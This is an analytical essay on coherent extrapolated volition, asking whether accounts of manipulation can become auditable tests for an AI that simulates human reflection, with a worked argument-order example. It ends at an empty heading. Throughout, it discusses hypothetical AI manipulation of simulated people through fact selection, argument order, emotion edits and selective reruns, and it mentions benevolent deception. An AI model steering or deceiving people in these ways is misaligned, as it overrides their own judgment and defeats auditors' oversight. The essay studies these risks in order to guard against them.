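# Philosophical accounts of manipulation as tests for an AI that simulates human reflection

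## Extrapolated volition and the points at which an AI influences it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, published it in 2004 at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI built on CEV would work out what people would want after longer and better-informed reflection, and act where those wants agree, rather than simply doing what people ask or following moral rules written by its programmers. Working out what people would want is called *extrapolation*. In Yudkowsky's description, the AI does this by using models of individual minds to simulate each person's further reflection and see what that person ends up wanting.

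In CEV, the AI has to decide which facts the simulated person learns and in what order, which arguments she hears, and who presents them. The AI is then the *influencer*, and the *simulated person*, its model of a real one, is the *target*. If the target changes her mind because she has heard good reasons, the new view plausibly still belongs to the real person, whereas if she changes it because the AI exploited her fears, the view belongs more to the AI. Most people would want to keep such manipulation out of the extrapolation, but it is hard to define manipulation precisely enough for a machine to apply the definition.

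### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A and his *volition* is for box B. He argues that handing over box A would not help Fred, because Fred would be disappointed and would later wish he had chosen differently. Yudkowsky adds that Fred wanted the box with the diamond all along and would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was there.

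In the diamond example, these reasons all support the same choice, but a persuasive helper could undermine some of them more easily than others. Someone with enough influence over Fred could make him delighted with an empty box, and then he would feel no disappointment or regret. What Fred wanted beforehand, and what he would have chosen if he had learned where the diamond was, are harder to tamper with afterwards.

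The helper also has a choice of methods. Yudkowsky mentions advising Fred, opening both boxes for him to look, giving him box B, burning box A with a flamethrower, and quietly moving the diamond into box A. Opening the boxes gives Fred a reason to change his request, whereas burning box A does not. The difference hardly matters in this case, since Fred gets the diamond either way.

It matters more when the question is hard. Yudkowsky next makes Fred a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred's volition is concerning the code of a safe AI. Now one missing fact is not enough. Fred would have to learn whole disciplines, acquire skills, and face moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and even a successful crash course would take years. Yudkowsky adds that different possible Freds, educated from the same starting point, would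 probably write different AIs, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of them. This is *path dependence*: the result of reflection varies with the order or route by which the same material is met. (Yudkowsky has chance events in mind, so his Freds may also meet different material, which makes matters worse.)

Yudkowsky uses the term *dynamic* for the procedure that turns a model of Fred, plus whatever else the AI knows, into a statement of Fred's volition. He warns that the label guarantees nothing, since one could also apply it to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. An extrapolation in which the AI has manipulated Fred into changing his mind is a less absurd example of the same fault, because the answer it produces is not Fred's.

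### The four idealizations

An *idealization* is a change that the AI makes to the simulated person or their situation to improve the reflection. Yudkowsky names four.

The simulation should model the person as if they "knew more", like Fred when he learns where the diamond is, and "thought faster". For example, someone might plan to get a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would find a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky stretches "thought faster" to cover thinking *smarter*, including straightforward extensions of existing thought processes with more neurons or computing power.

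People should also be "more the people we wished we were", so the extrapolation takes into account the traits they would change in themselves if they could. Finally, they should have "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky does not want the AI to model the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell, because people develop in company and become kinder partly through other people.

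Under further clauses, the AI acts where the extrapolations converge and where different people's wishes support each other. A person's own wishes also determine which of their desires count. The AI checks whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before it works out what he wants.

Yudkowsky wrote in the middle of the text that it was already obsolete, because in drafting it he had confused the first procedure an AI might use to ask what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He kept the idealizations and demoted some of his rules about how much agreement the AI needs. Arbital, an AI alignment wiki to which he later contributed, has a more cautious version, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. It recommends CEV for a project's second advanced AI at the earliest, and says that even a term like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden.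 It also regroups the idealizations into more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge and self-control.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduces three quantities, which he calls ad hoc, for describing how an extrapolation can go badly.

*Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random or that nobody can compute. Where the spread is large, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Your volition about bananas is muddled if you would not want the banana once you had it but would complain if you did not get it. Fred's volition is also muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant at finding box A empty.

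*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now, and whether the AI reached it by firm steps. The person's actual decision is "ground zero". At short distance, the person would readily agree with the volition once someone explained it. A medium-distance volition "would require extended education and argument before it became massively obvious in retrospect". At long distance, the present person would find the volition incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

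Distance depends on how easily someone could explain a conclusion, and limiting it gives some protection against manipulation in ordinary life. Yudkowsky thinks that a human helping a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, and that if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the matter is settled. But the definition does not restrict how someone explains the conclusion, so a gifted manipulator can win ready agreement where an honest but clumsy teacher fails. By this measure, manipulation shortens distance. "Obvious in retrospect" has a similar weakness, since a convert to a cult may well find its doctrine obvious in retrospect.

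Spread can also go undetected unless the AI tries more than one course of education. If it runs only one and the simulated Fred responds predictably, no spread is visible, however differently he would have responded to another. Some current writers no longer expect a single answer. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats CEV as a forerunner of its own programme for AI that supports human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. That may be right, but an AI that simulates reflection still has to choose which course to simulate.

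### Where the influence enters

The AI's first point of influence is the choice of facts. A superintelligence would know far more than any human-like mind could take in, so in practice "knew more" means knowing a selection of those facts. In the example of the two boxes, one fact is enough, and nobody would dispute which. A question about how to treat future generations may have thousands of relevant truths, and different selections of them will lead the same person to different conclusions.

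Philosophers have discussed a small version of this in the debate about "nudges", Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's word for subtle, non-coercive influences that steer people towards better choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes that even a nudge that only supplies information might be manipulative because of which information it includes. Nutrition labels, for instance, may lead people to choose food for health when they would otherwise have chosen it for taste. Patients also seem more willing to have an operation when the surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon who gives both figures still has to give one first.

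Giving the simulated person everything at once may not avoid questions of order. Yudkowsky does at one point describe the extrapolation as reaching into a mind and inserting new knowledge, but a recognizably human mind still has to think that knowledge through one thing after another, and whatever comes to mind first may influence the rest. Inserting a belief is also more drastic than choosing the order in which someone learns things. If a belief simply appears in Fred's head, without his having looked in the box or heard from anyone who has, he has no reason for it.

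The next point of influence is the "extended education and argument" that medium distance requires. Yudkowsky imagines having someone sit and think for a year, or seeing what their opinion would be after fifty more years of growing up. The AI is then in the position of a teacher who sets the syllabus, picks the examples and decides when the course is over. A person who is wavering can come out on either side depending on when the AI stops the run.

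Arbital's page on the alignment target gives a small example, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help would be to predict what this person would ask for after learning about circular preferences. If the prediction varies wildly with exactly how one explains the concept, the page recommends falling back on something simpler, such as whatever the person would pick with all three on offer. The rule is sensible for pizza, but it is less clear what the simple fallback would be for someone reflecting on the future of humanity.

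A third way the AI can influence the simulated person is through conversations with other people. Having "grown up farther together" means that the simulated person talks to others, who are models too. The AI decides who meets whom, so it can expose Fred to an argument by having him meet someone who will make it. Yudkowsky writes that the extrapolation may judge some ways in which ideas spread not worth following. For example, it need not search out the most appealing trash-talk television. That seems reasonable, but it means that something in the process is already sorting good social influences from bad ones.

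The most drastic kind of influence is the *direct edit*, an idealization that changes a mental state without giving the person a reason. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that his other reasons are rationalizations. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. This hope would grow stronger over the years, even after he gave up the myths he now attaches to it. The AI then works out what would happen if it reduced Fred's hatred. The resulting Fred would repudiate the plan and be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. He calls this a medium-distance extrapolation.

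Fred could have received everything up to the last step as information. That happens in a similar case in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, where someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it from the goodness of his heart. He changes his mind when he sees a printout of his own emotions and finds a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. He has learned something about himself that gives him a reason, whereas Fred learns nothing when the AI turns down his hatred.

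The edit is only a shortcut if the informed Fred and the edited Fred would reach the same view. But Fred might read the whole printout, admit that he hates Steve, and still want him dead, in which case the edit alone determines the result. Some philosophers would reject any such edit because it bypasses Fred's reason. Yudkowsky defends it on the grounds that Fred himself wishes to stop hating, so the edit carries out his own wish, which is a form of advance approval. For the same reason, Yudkowsky is wary of programmers who would extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred on their own authority, because they would then be deciding which emotions are good.

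The same Arbital page offers the principle that swallowing a pill can change your moral opinions but not what is right. If a pill would make you approve of murder, that is no argument for murder. But lowering Fred's hatred is rather like giving him a pill. It is easy to reject the murder pill because everybody already knows the right answer about murder. The principle provides no way to recognize a bad pill when the answer is still open, and open questions are the ones that call for extrapolation.

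Simulation also increases the AI's influence at every entry point because it allows repeated attempts. A human persuader usually gets only one, but the AI can run the reflection, reject the result, and restart with a different opening as many times as its computing power allows. The run it finally uses may seem entirely natural to the person being simulated.

### What "manipulation" ordinarily marks off

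The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces ordinary manipulation with an example. Tonya plans to do one thing, and Irving wants her to do another. He has tried giving her reasons and failed, and he is unwilling to use force. He can still charm her, exaggerate the benefits of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. People would call all of these tactics manipulation, or at least be tempted to.

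Speakers thus use the word "manipulation" for influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Rational persuasion gives the target reasons and leaves the decision to her. Coercion forces her, typically with a threat she cannot reasonably resist. Some influence that is neither may be innocent rather than manipulative. Philosophers disagree about this, and any account of manipulation has to take a position on it.

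The encyclopedia separates two easily confused questions. The identification question is how to tell which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, when it is wrong, why. An answer to one limits the answers to the other. For example, if someone defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is absolutely wrong, they must conclude that nobody may ever influence anyone except by rational persuasion, which few would accept.

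For an AI that extrapolates people, identifying manipulation comes before evaluating it, and it matters even if the evaluation question turns out to have a strange answer. It is not obvious whom the AI wrongs when it manipulates a model of a person. Yudkowsky hopes that the AI can extrapolate people without creating simulations that are themselves persons, and if it can, there is nobody inside the simulation to wrong. But the real Fred has a complaint if the AI then acts in his name on a conclusion it planted in his model. Even if nobody has a complaint, the manipulation defeats the purpose of the extrapolation, which was to find out what Fred would want.

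In debates about free will, philosophers use "manipulation" in a different sense. It usually means programming or reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states, by supernatural intervention, neurological engineering or radical brainwashing. The encyclopedia calls this *global* manipulation. Philosophers use it to argue that nobody in a deterministic universe is free, because the victim does not seem free and living in a deterministic universe seems relevantly like being such a victim. Few people have studied how global manipulation relates to everyday manipulation, such as Irving's manipulation of Tonya.

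The simulation resembles everyday manipulation in its methods and the free will examples in its degree of control. Most of its methods are everyday ones, such as choosing facts, arranging arguments and picking company. Direct edits are an exception, because they use the engineering methods of the free will examples, though they change only one emotion at a time. But the AI's control is close to global. Irving has to compete with Tonya's friends, her memory and her plans for the afternoon, whereas a simulated person encounters only what the AI allows, possibly for fifty simulated years. A long enough series of small everyday influences could replace most of what she believes and wants.

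Accounts of everyday manipulation are still the better place to look for a rule, because the AI has to sort individual influences into those it may use and those it may not. Accounts designed for total reprogramming give little help with that. The free will debate is also about whether the victim is responsible for what she does, and no one is proposing to hold a simulated person responsible. But the debate does provide a useful warning that an AI could pass the test at every step and still end up with a person very unlike the one it started with.

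### Two kinds of test

To use an account of manipulation, the AI has to turn it into a test, and what the test requires matters a great deal. The two terms below are working definitions for this purpose and do not come from the literature on manipulation.

An *operational test* is one that somebody can run on records and reruns of the simulation, with results that independent auditors would agree on. For example, auditors can rerun the simulation with the AI presenting the arguments in reverse order and check whether the simulated person reaches a different conclusion.

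A *judgment-dependent test* can be applied only after someone decides which reasoning, belief or emotion is correct. An example is "Did she give the opening argument more weight than it deserved?" Two auditors with identical records can answer this differently if they disagree about how much weight the argument deserved.

Checking whether the AI told Fred the truth about the boxes is a borderline case. It requires a correct belief about where the diamond is, but anyone can open the boxes, so the auditors will agree without relying on the AI's opinion. For plain matters of fact, then, a truth check can count as operational. *Position* (2026), which proposes holding AI systems to a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, argues that CEV's extrapolation already presupposes accuracy and competence, and that these can be checked against the outside world today, unlike CEV's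 final output. It argues that extrapolation does not guarantee honesty, because an AI that concluded that idealized humanity endorses some benevolent deception would deceive. The extrapolation itself has a similar gap, because "knew more" requires true facts but does not exclude true facts chosen to mislead.

A judgment-dependent test needs a verdict about what counts as correct reasoning, and during a simulation the AI would supply that verdict. Such a test might work very well if the AI judges arguments better than any human does. But the extrapolation was meant to discover what people would conclude, including what they would come to regard as good reasoning. If the AI settles that beforehand and rejects every influence that leads people to a different view, the result rests on the AI's judgment rather than theirs. Some might accept that, but it would be a different proposal from CEV,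 and auditors could not check it from the records.

Yudkowsky saw a version of this difficulty. He wanted to set up the extrapolation so that approximating its answer would be "a question of simple fact". He also pointed out that you cannot ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser, since the question uses the word being defined. He proposes working in stages instead. You ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, let that slightly wiser self choose the next definition, and keep track of the growing distance from your present self. This removes the circularity but not the AI's influence, because at the first stage the AI has to choose what "knew more" will consist of, and there is not yet a wiser self to judge whether it chose fairly.

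The later writings have the same problem in a different place. Arbital's page on the moral theory lets people consider more arguments "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain", for example with rotating spiral patterns of pixels that might change someone's mind without being an argument for anything. To separate valid arguments from things that merely change minds, it appeals to conditions that people would endorse. But the AI finds out what people would endorse on reflection by extrapolating them. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay about the view that you should value what an idealized version of you would value, lists circularity and indeterminacy among that view's problems, and the brain-hacking clause is vulnerable to both.

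An operational test can still be a bad one. "Reject any influence that changes the conclusion" is operational, but it would stop the AI from telling Fred where the diamond is. That error is a *false alarm*, in which the test rejects a legitimate influence. The opposite error is a *miss*, in which the test lets a manipulative influence through. Many tests also need a *baseline*, a course of reflection to compare with the influenced one, and choosing a baseline may require the same judgment that the test was designed to avoid.

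### The Ana example

It helps to try every account on the same case. The person in the case below is invented, and the numbers do not come from any experiment.

Ana is a simulated person who is reflecting on whether people in the distant future count as much as people alive now. She hears four arguments, each with a strength of 1 and each containing only true statements. Two are in favour, for example that pain four centuries from now will hurt as much as pain today, and that future people will live with many of the bad effects of present choices but have no say in them. Two are against, perhaps that nearly every society has recognized stronger duties to people close by, and that most people in the distant future would never exist if people today chose differently, so it is hard to say that today's choices make them worse off.

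The AI picks the order in which Ana hears the arguments, and she gives more weight to the earlier ones. The first gets a weight of 1, the second 0.5, the third 0.25 and the fourth 0.125. She adds the weights of the arguments for the view that future people count as much, and subtracts the weights of those against it. She accepts the view if the total is above zero and rejects it if the total is below zero.

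If it puts both favourable arguments at the front, the total is 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.125 = +1.125. The reverse order gives −1.125. Four arguments can come in 24 orders, and these fall into six patterns:

| Pattern | Total | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| for, for, against, against | +1.125 | 4 |
| for, against, for, against | +0.625 | 4 |
| for, against, against, for | +0.375 | 4 |
| against, for, for, against | −0.375 | 4 |
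| against, for, against, for | −0.625 | 4 |
| against, against, for, for | −1.125 | 4 |

So 12 orders end positive and 12 negative, and whichever side opens wins. With these weights, the last three arguments have a combined weight of 0.875, so they cannot outweigh the first, which has a weight of 1. The opening side also wins when the weights fall more slowly. Suppose each weight is *r* times the one before, with *r* strictly between 0 and 1. The least favourable pattern that opens with an argument in favour is then for, against, against, for. Its total is 1 − *r* − *r*² + *r*³, which equals (1 − *r*)(1 − *r*²) and is always positive. Even at *r* = 0.9, where Ana gives each argument only 10% less weight than the one before, the opening side still wins, though the total can be as small as 0.019. The order stops mattering only when all the weights are equal, in which case every order gives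 0 and Ana stays undecided.

The AI in this example controls only the order of the four arguments, and that order determines the answer. It tells no lies, omits no arguments, makes no threats and edits nothing in Ana's mind. It may have put the favourable arguments first because it wanted Ana to agree with them, or because a list happened to be sorted that way, but the total is +1.125 in either case.

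If the AI simulates Ana's reflection with the arguments in only one order, it will report a definite conclusion with, in CEV's terms, no spread. If it runs all 24 orders, it will find her evenly split, and on Yudkowsky's account it should leave the question open. That is a much better outcome, but it depends on the AI treating the order as uncertain when the AI in fact controls it. Running every order also becomes impractical as the number of arguments grows. Twenty arguments have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so the AI would have to choose a sample.

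The order of arguments matters more when there are many people like Ana. If a million of them hear the same side first, they all agree, firmly and without spread, which CEV counts as strong grounds for action. If the order is random for each person, they divide roughly in half. Yudkowsky insists that the AI must not force people's volitions to cohere, and that "humanity wants nothing in particular here" is a possible answer. He allows a small search for a version of the procedure that yields agreement, in which the AI varies how far it extrapolates and tries two orders of evaluation, meaning the order of the procedure's questions, not the order in which people hear arguments. If the AI ran a similar search over the order of arguments, it would find agreement on its first attempt, in favour of whichever side it had put first.

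The AI had to pick some order for Ana, but that does not settle whether it was at fault for the order it chose. Some defenders of nudges argue that surgeons and cafeteria managers are not at fault for influencing people, because they cannot avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a packed subway train, where bumping into people is unavoidable, who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. He is still at fault for that bump, even though some bumping was inevitable.

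The case for 0 as the right answer assumes that the arguments are equally strong and that Ana's habit of favouring the early ones is a bias. The example stipulates that each argument has a strength of 1, but with real arguments somebody would have to judge the strengths and decide whether an early argument deserves extra weight. Perhaps it sometimes does, if it properly shapes how one understands the rest. Auditors who reran the simulation with the order reversed would see Ana's conclusion flip, but they could not tell from the records which of her two conclusions, if either, was mistaken.

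## Hidden influence

If someone asked Ana why she accepts that future people count as much as present people, she would name the arguments she heard but not their order, because she does not know that the order mattered. On one family of accounts, this ignorance makes an influence manipulative.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. Manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The definition is general, although they have online advertising and political campaigns in mind. An influence is covert if the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it "were they to try and understand what was impacting their decision-making process". The second condition excludes influences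 that people overlook but would easily notice if they looked.

The definition rests on Susser and colleagues' view that people, though constantly influenced, can still make up their own minds because they usually notice the influences and take account of them. Someone who knows that a salesman works on commission can discount his praise. The target of a hidden influence can't do this, which is why people who discover one afterwards feel like puppets. Lying is one way to hide an influence, as when someone gets their partner to clean the house by pretending that one of their mothers is about to visit. True statements can also hide an influence, if the manipulator frames them cleverly or mentions what everyone else has chosen.

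### What the influencer hides

*The Concept of Manipulation* (Ware, 1981) brought the idea of hidden influence to political theory. At the time, Ware found manipulation to be one of the least studied concepts in the family of power and control. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his account, the target of manipulation lacks knowledge or understanding of how the manipulator influences her. Including "understanding" is useful because Ana knows which argument she heard first but does not understand how hearing it first affected her.

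Alan Strudler gave a different version in 2005, which he called sufficient for manipulation but not exhaustive. In his version, the manipulator changes someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The person must be unaware of the chain, and the influence must depend on that ignorance. Suppose the AI secretly arranges for Fred to walk past while box B is open. Fred does not know that the AI arranged this and could not easily find out, but he would still ask for box B if he knew, so Strudler's condition is not met. On the definition of Susser and colleagues, the influence is covert, and it is not manipulation only because it exploits no weakness in how Fred decides.

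On other accounts, the manipulator hides an intention. The encyclopedia quotes Radim Belohrad (2019), who holds that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield (2020), who holds that manipulation requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) write that what stays hidden may be the intention, the process of influence or the outcome the manipulator wants.

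Auditors could sometimes check for a hidden intention by comparing what the AI tells Ana with its records. If it tells her that it is giving her a balanced introduction, but its logs show that it tried all 24 orders and kept the one with the highest total, its stated intention doesn't match what it did. If the logs show no search, the auditors have much less evidence. If the AI never tells Ana anything about its purposes, it projects no intention that they could compare with the records.

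A hidden intention may also leave the target's reasoning unaffected. Jongepier and Klenk describe a politician who finds that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office, though she does not care about it herself. Voters who learned this might well stop supporting her, but they would have no reason to change their minds about the environment, because the arguments would be as good as before. For an AI that extrapolates people's views on a question, a hidden process is therefore a greater threat than a hidden motive.

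### The disclosure test

Strudler's condition is the easiest to turn into a test, because the AI can tell the simulated person what they didn't know and see whether the effect remains.

1. The AI runs the reflection and records every choice it makes about facts, order, company and stopping point, including any earlier runs it threw away. It saves the simulated person's final state and her conclusion.
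2. Someone writes a disclosure from this record. Susser and colleagues argue that merely notifying people that they are targets does not neutralize manipulation, since they would also have to understand who the manipulator is, what strategies are in use, and why. The disclosure should cover all of this, and add what happened in reruns where the AI chose differently.
3. The AI restarts the simulated person from the saved state, gives her the disclosure, and lets her go back over the material for as long as she likes.
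4. A second copy of her gets an equally long message about something unrelated and the same time to think. People sometimes change their minds just because they get a second chance, and this copy shows how often that happens.
5. The auditors compare the conclusions. An influence passes if the conclusion stands after disclosure, and fails if it changes in a way that the second copy does not explain.

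Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, uses a closely related "sunlight test". A practice fails if it works only without the other person's understanding and consent. He applies the test by reflecting on the practice, whereas the AI can try disclosing it.

Suppose Ana heard the two favourable arguments first and ended at +1.125. The AI now tells her that it chose this order to win her agreement, and that the reverse order would have left her at −1.125. She could respond in several ways.

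| Ana's response | Weights of the four arguments | New total |
|---|---|---|
| keeps her old weights | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | +1.125 |
| corrects halfway | 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 | +0.5625 |
| corrects fully | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| distrusts the opening pair | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | −1 |

If Ana corrects fully, she no longer accepts the view and the test rejects the order, as one would hope. If she corrects only partly, she still accepts the view. Suppose she moves each weight a fraction *c* of the way towards 1. Her total is then (1 − *c*) × 1.125, which is positive for every *c* below 1. Even after she removes nine tenths of the effect, her total is +0.1125, and an auditor who checks only whether she accepts the view will approve the order. To catch this, the auditors can also disclose the order to an Ana who heard the opposing arguments first. With the same correction, her total is −0.1125. The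 two Anas still disagree after both have been told about the order, so the order is still deciding the answer.

In the last row, Ana judges the arguments more harshly because she resents being steered. The original order fails the test, which shows that something is wrong with +1.125. But the failure doesn't show what the right value is, and nobody should take −1 as her considered view either.

Ana may also keep her old weights on purpose because she thinks the first argument deserved to count for more. Someone who regards her habit as a bias will say the test missed it. But the test lets Ana, rather than that person or the AI, decide whether the order was a good reason. This is its main attraction for CEV.

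### Influences that survive disclosure

People commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are hard for the target to overlook. The encyclopedia raises this as an objection to hidden-influence accounts. It extends the objection to accounts that require only the intention to be hidden, since a teenager who nags for a new phone obviously wants the phone. Whitfield answers that the manipulator needs only plausible deniability, but the encyclopedia questions whether nagging and peer pressure depend even on that.

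Suppose a friend in Ana's simulation tells her every day for a year that decent people care about the distant future, and Ana gives in. She already knows that her friend has been nagging her, so disclosing it doesn't change her conclusion, and the test permits the nagging. Defenders of the account have several replies. Susser and colleagues suspect that open tempting and guilting are usually failed attempts at covert influence. That does not fit the teenager, who never tried to hide anything. Jongepier and Klenk mention that open pressure could be reclassified as coercion, which seems too strong for a parent who could still say no. They also suggest that someone can know in a detached way that another person is trying to influence them, yet not realize it in the moment, for example while enthralled by a date. That reply is more promising, but it creates a problem for the test, since Ana might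 read the disclosure and still know about the influence only in this detached way.

Unlike in everyday nagging, the AI put the friend in the simulation. Ana might discount a year of nagging once she learned this. But she might not, because, as Jongepier and Klenk note, people can recognize a guilt trip, feel guilty anyway, and act on the guilt.

The disclosure test fails more seriously when the influence changes the person who will judge the disclosure. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI lowers Fred's hatred of Steve. The edit passes the test because Fred, who no longer hates anyone, will be grateful when the AI tells him what it did. An edit that increased his hatred could also pass if it left him glad to hate. In general, the more an influence changes someone, the more likely it is to pass. The AI could instead describe the edit to the unedited Fred, but it would then be asking for his approval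 in advance, which is the test from a different account of manipulation.

There are false alarms too, and Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, supplies the material for one. He argues that people hold many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to their family or group, while also taking those beliefs as evidence of how well they reason. A persuader who works on the personal reasons covertly treats them as puppet strings, and Marshall calls this prima facie manipulation. A persuader who mentions them openly is insulting, because she implies that the other person did not reason well. Suppose, then, that the AI had a neighbour present a sound argument to Ana because she trusts her neighbours. Telling her so may sting enough that she drops the argument to prove her independence. The test then rejects the influence because of how the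 news felt. (The second copy does not help, since nobody insulted her.)

Marshall adds that even underhand rhetorical tricks may not be disrespectful if the person gives fully informed, rational consent. An AI could therefore ask Ana beforehand whether she minds if it chooses the order. If she says she doesn't, steering her may no longer wrong her, but the order still takes her to +1.125.

### True evidence left out

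Everything Ana hears is true. A persuader can go further and offer only good arguments, yet still control the outcome by leaving things out. In Breakey's example, a strongly pro-choice speaker is talking with Bob about abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would take as reasons for caution, but she avoids mentioning them because she believes they would mislead him.

Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and defines it by five conditions. The persuader aims to convince the listener of a thesis. She sincerely believes that the thesis is true and rationally justified. She knows correct information that she suspects he might consider important evidence against the thesis. She deliberately omits this information because she fears it will mislead him. He has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey argues that this wrongs the listener, who would naturally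 want to decide on all the evidence he considers relevant.

He does not count foregrounding some evidence, or framing a discussion around it, as rational manipulation, partly because nobody has unlimited time to present a case. Ana's AI omits nothing, so it is not a rational manipulator. Limited time becomes a weaker excuse in long or repeated discussions, and an AI with fifty simulated years can hardly use it to defend an omission.

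The other exception covers omissions that the listener has reason to expect. Jurors, for instance, know that strict rules keep some evidence from them, such as a defendant's past misconduct. An AI could also announce at the start that it will withhold true facts it expects to mislead people. It would then fall outside Breakey's definition, but Ana would still be reasoning from facts the AI had selected, and unlike most listeners, she could not look elsewhere.

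The AI can apply the disclosure test to Bob in two ways. It can tell him only that the speaker left something out, but then he cannot judge whether the omission matters. Or it can tell him the omitted facts. If the speaker was right that he would reason badly from them, he will change his mind, and the test will reject an omission that had kept him from error. If she was wrong, the same change of mind exposes a real manipulation. The records look alike in both cases, so the test depends here on someone's judgment of whether the facts support Bob's new conclusion.

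The AI could add an explanation of why it thinks the facts are irrelevant. That seems fairer to Bob than silence, but the explanation is another influence on him, and the AI writes it.

### What a simulated person can find out

Susser and colleagues' definition depends on what the target could "easily" become aware of. The word is vague but usable in everyday life, where a shopper can ask who paid for an advertisement. But a simulated person can discover only what the AI puts within her reach. The AI could file a full account of its methods in a library that Ana never visits, then claim that she could have looked. Susser and colleagues also observe that people stop noticing the devices they use every day and attend only to what comes through them, and the simulation that makes up Ana's whole world is such a device.

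The AI could define "easily" numerically. It might make 100 copies of Ana, ask each to find out what has been influencing her, allow a simulated week, and count how many identify the order. If the auditors decide beforehand that an influence is hidden when fewer than 80 succeed, they will agree on the result. The week and the threshold of 80 are arbitrary, but that is tolerable in a safety rule. It is harder to specify what evidence the simulation should contain, and the copies can't find evidence that it leaves out. Ana would also find more as the AI improved her thinking, so the same influence might stop being hidden, which may be the right result.

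Ana may also not know that she is simulated. If so, she cannot trace anything in her life to the AI, and all its influence on her is covert, even when it tells her a plain truth. Only the clause about exploiting weaknesses then distinguishes telling her the truth from manipulating her, and someone has to decide which of her habits are weaknesses. Susser and colleagues make such judgments about nudges. They accept nutrition labels, which encourage people to slow down and reflect, but find it plausibly manipulative to put healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, because this uses a bias.

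Telling Ana that she is simulated creates its own problems. If the AI tells her at the start, she reflects knowing that she is a model and that her opinion may guide a powerful machine, unlike the real Ana. She might become strategic, or too upset to care about the distant future. If the AI waits until the end, any change of mind may come from the shock of that news rather than from learning about the order of the four arguments. The auditors can separate the two effects by telling two copies that they are simulated and telling only one of them about the order. This measures how disclosing the order affects people who know that they are simulated, which may have to serve as an approximation of how it would affect the real people.

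### Whether the regress stops

Disclosure is also an influence, and the AI chooses when and how to deliver it. Timing alone can decide the result. Suppose the AI tells Ana that it arranged the order to win her agreement, and she treats this as one more consideration against the view, with a strength of 1. If she hears it fifth, it gets a weight of 0.0625 and brings her total down only to +1.0625. She discounts it because she gives less weight to what she hears later, which is the habit the disclosure should expose. If she hears it before the arguments, it gets a weight of 1, the others move down a place, and her total is −1 + 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.0625 = −0.4375.

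The wording of a disclosure matters in the same way. "I put the favourable arguments first", "I steered you" and "every order favours one side" may all be true, and Ana may respond differently to each. To be consistent, the AI should then disclose how it worded the disclosure, but that second disclosure also has a wording, and so on.

Whether this does any harm depends on how close the question is. Suppose the arguments balance when Ana weighs them equally. The first disclosure cancels the effect of the order, but its wording adds 0.4 to her total. Each later disclosure cancels the previous push but adds one half as large, so her total falls to 0.2, 0.1 and then 0.05. It never reaches zero, so Ana still accepts the view after every round. If the auditors instead count her as undecided whenever her total is less than 0.1 from zero, the regress stops at the fourth disclosure. If the arguments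 favoured one side by 2, a push of 0.4 would not change her conclusion. The halving is only an assumption, and an AI that worded each disclosure to push as hard as the last would keep her total at 0.4.

A better way to stop the regress is to keep the AI from choosing the wording. The auditors could write a standard form before they see any results, or they could collect several forms from people with opposing views and try each on a separate copy of Ana. If every copy reaches the same conclusion, the choice of form did not determine it. The forms might still share a slant, but the AI would not have chosen it to suit a particular conclusion.

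### Which facts to disclose

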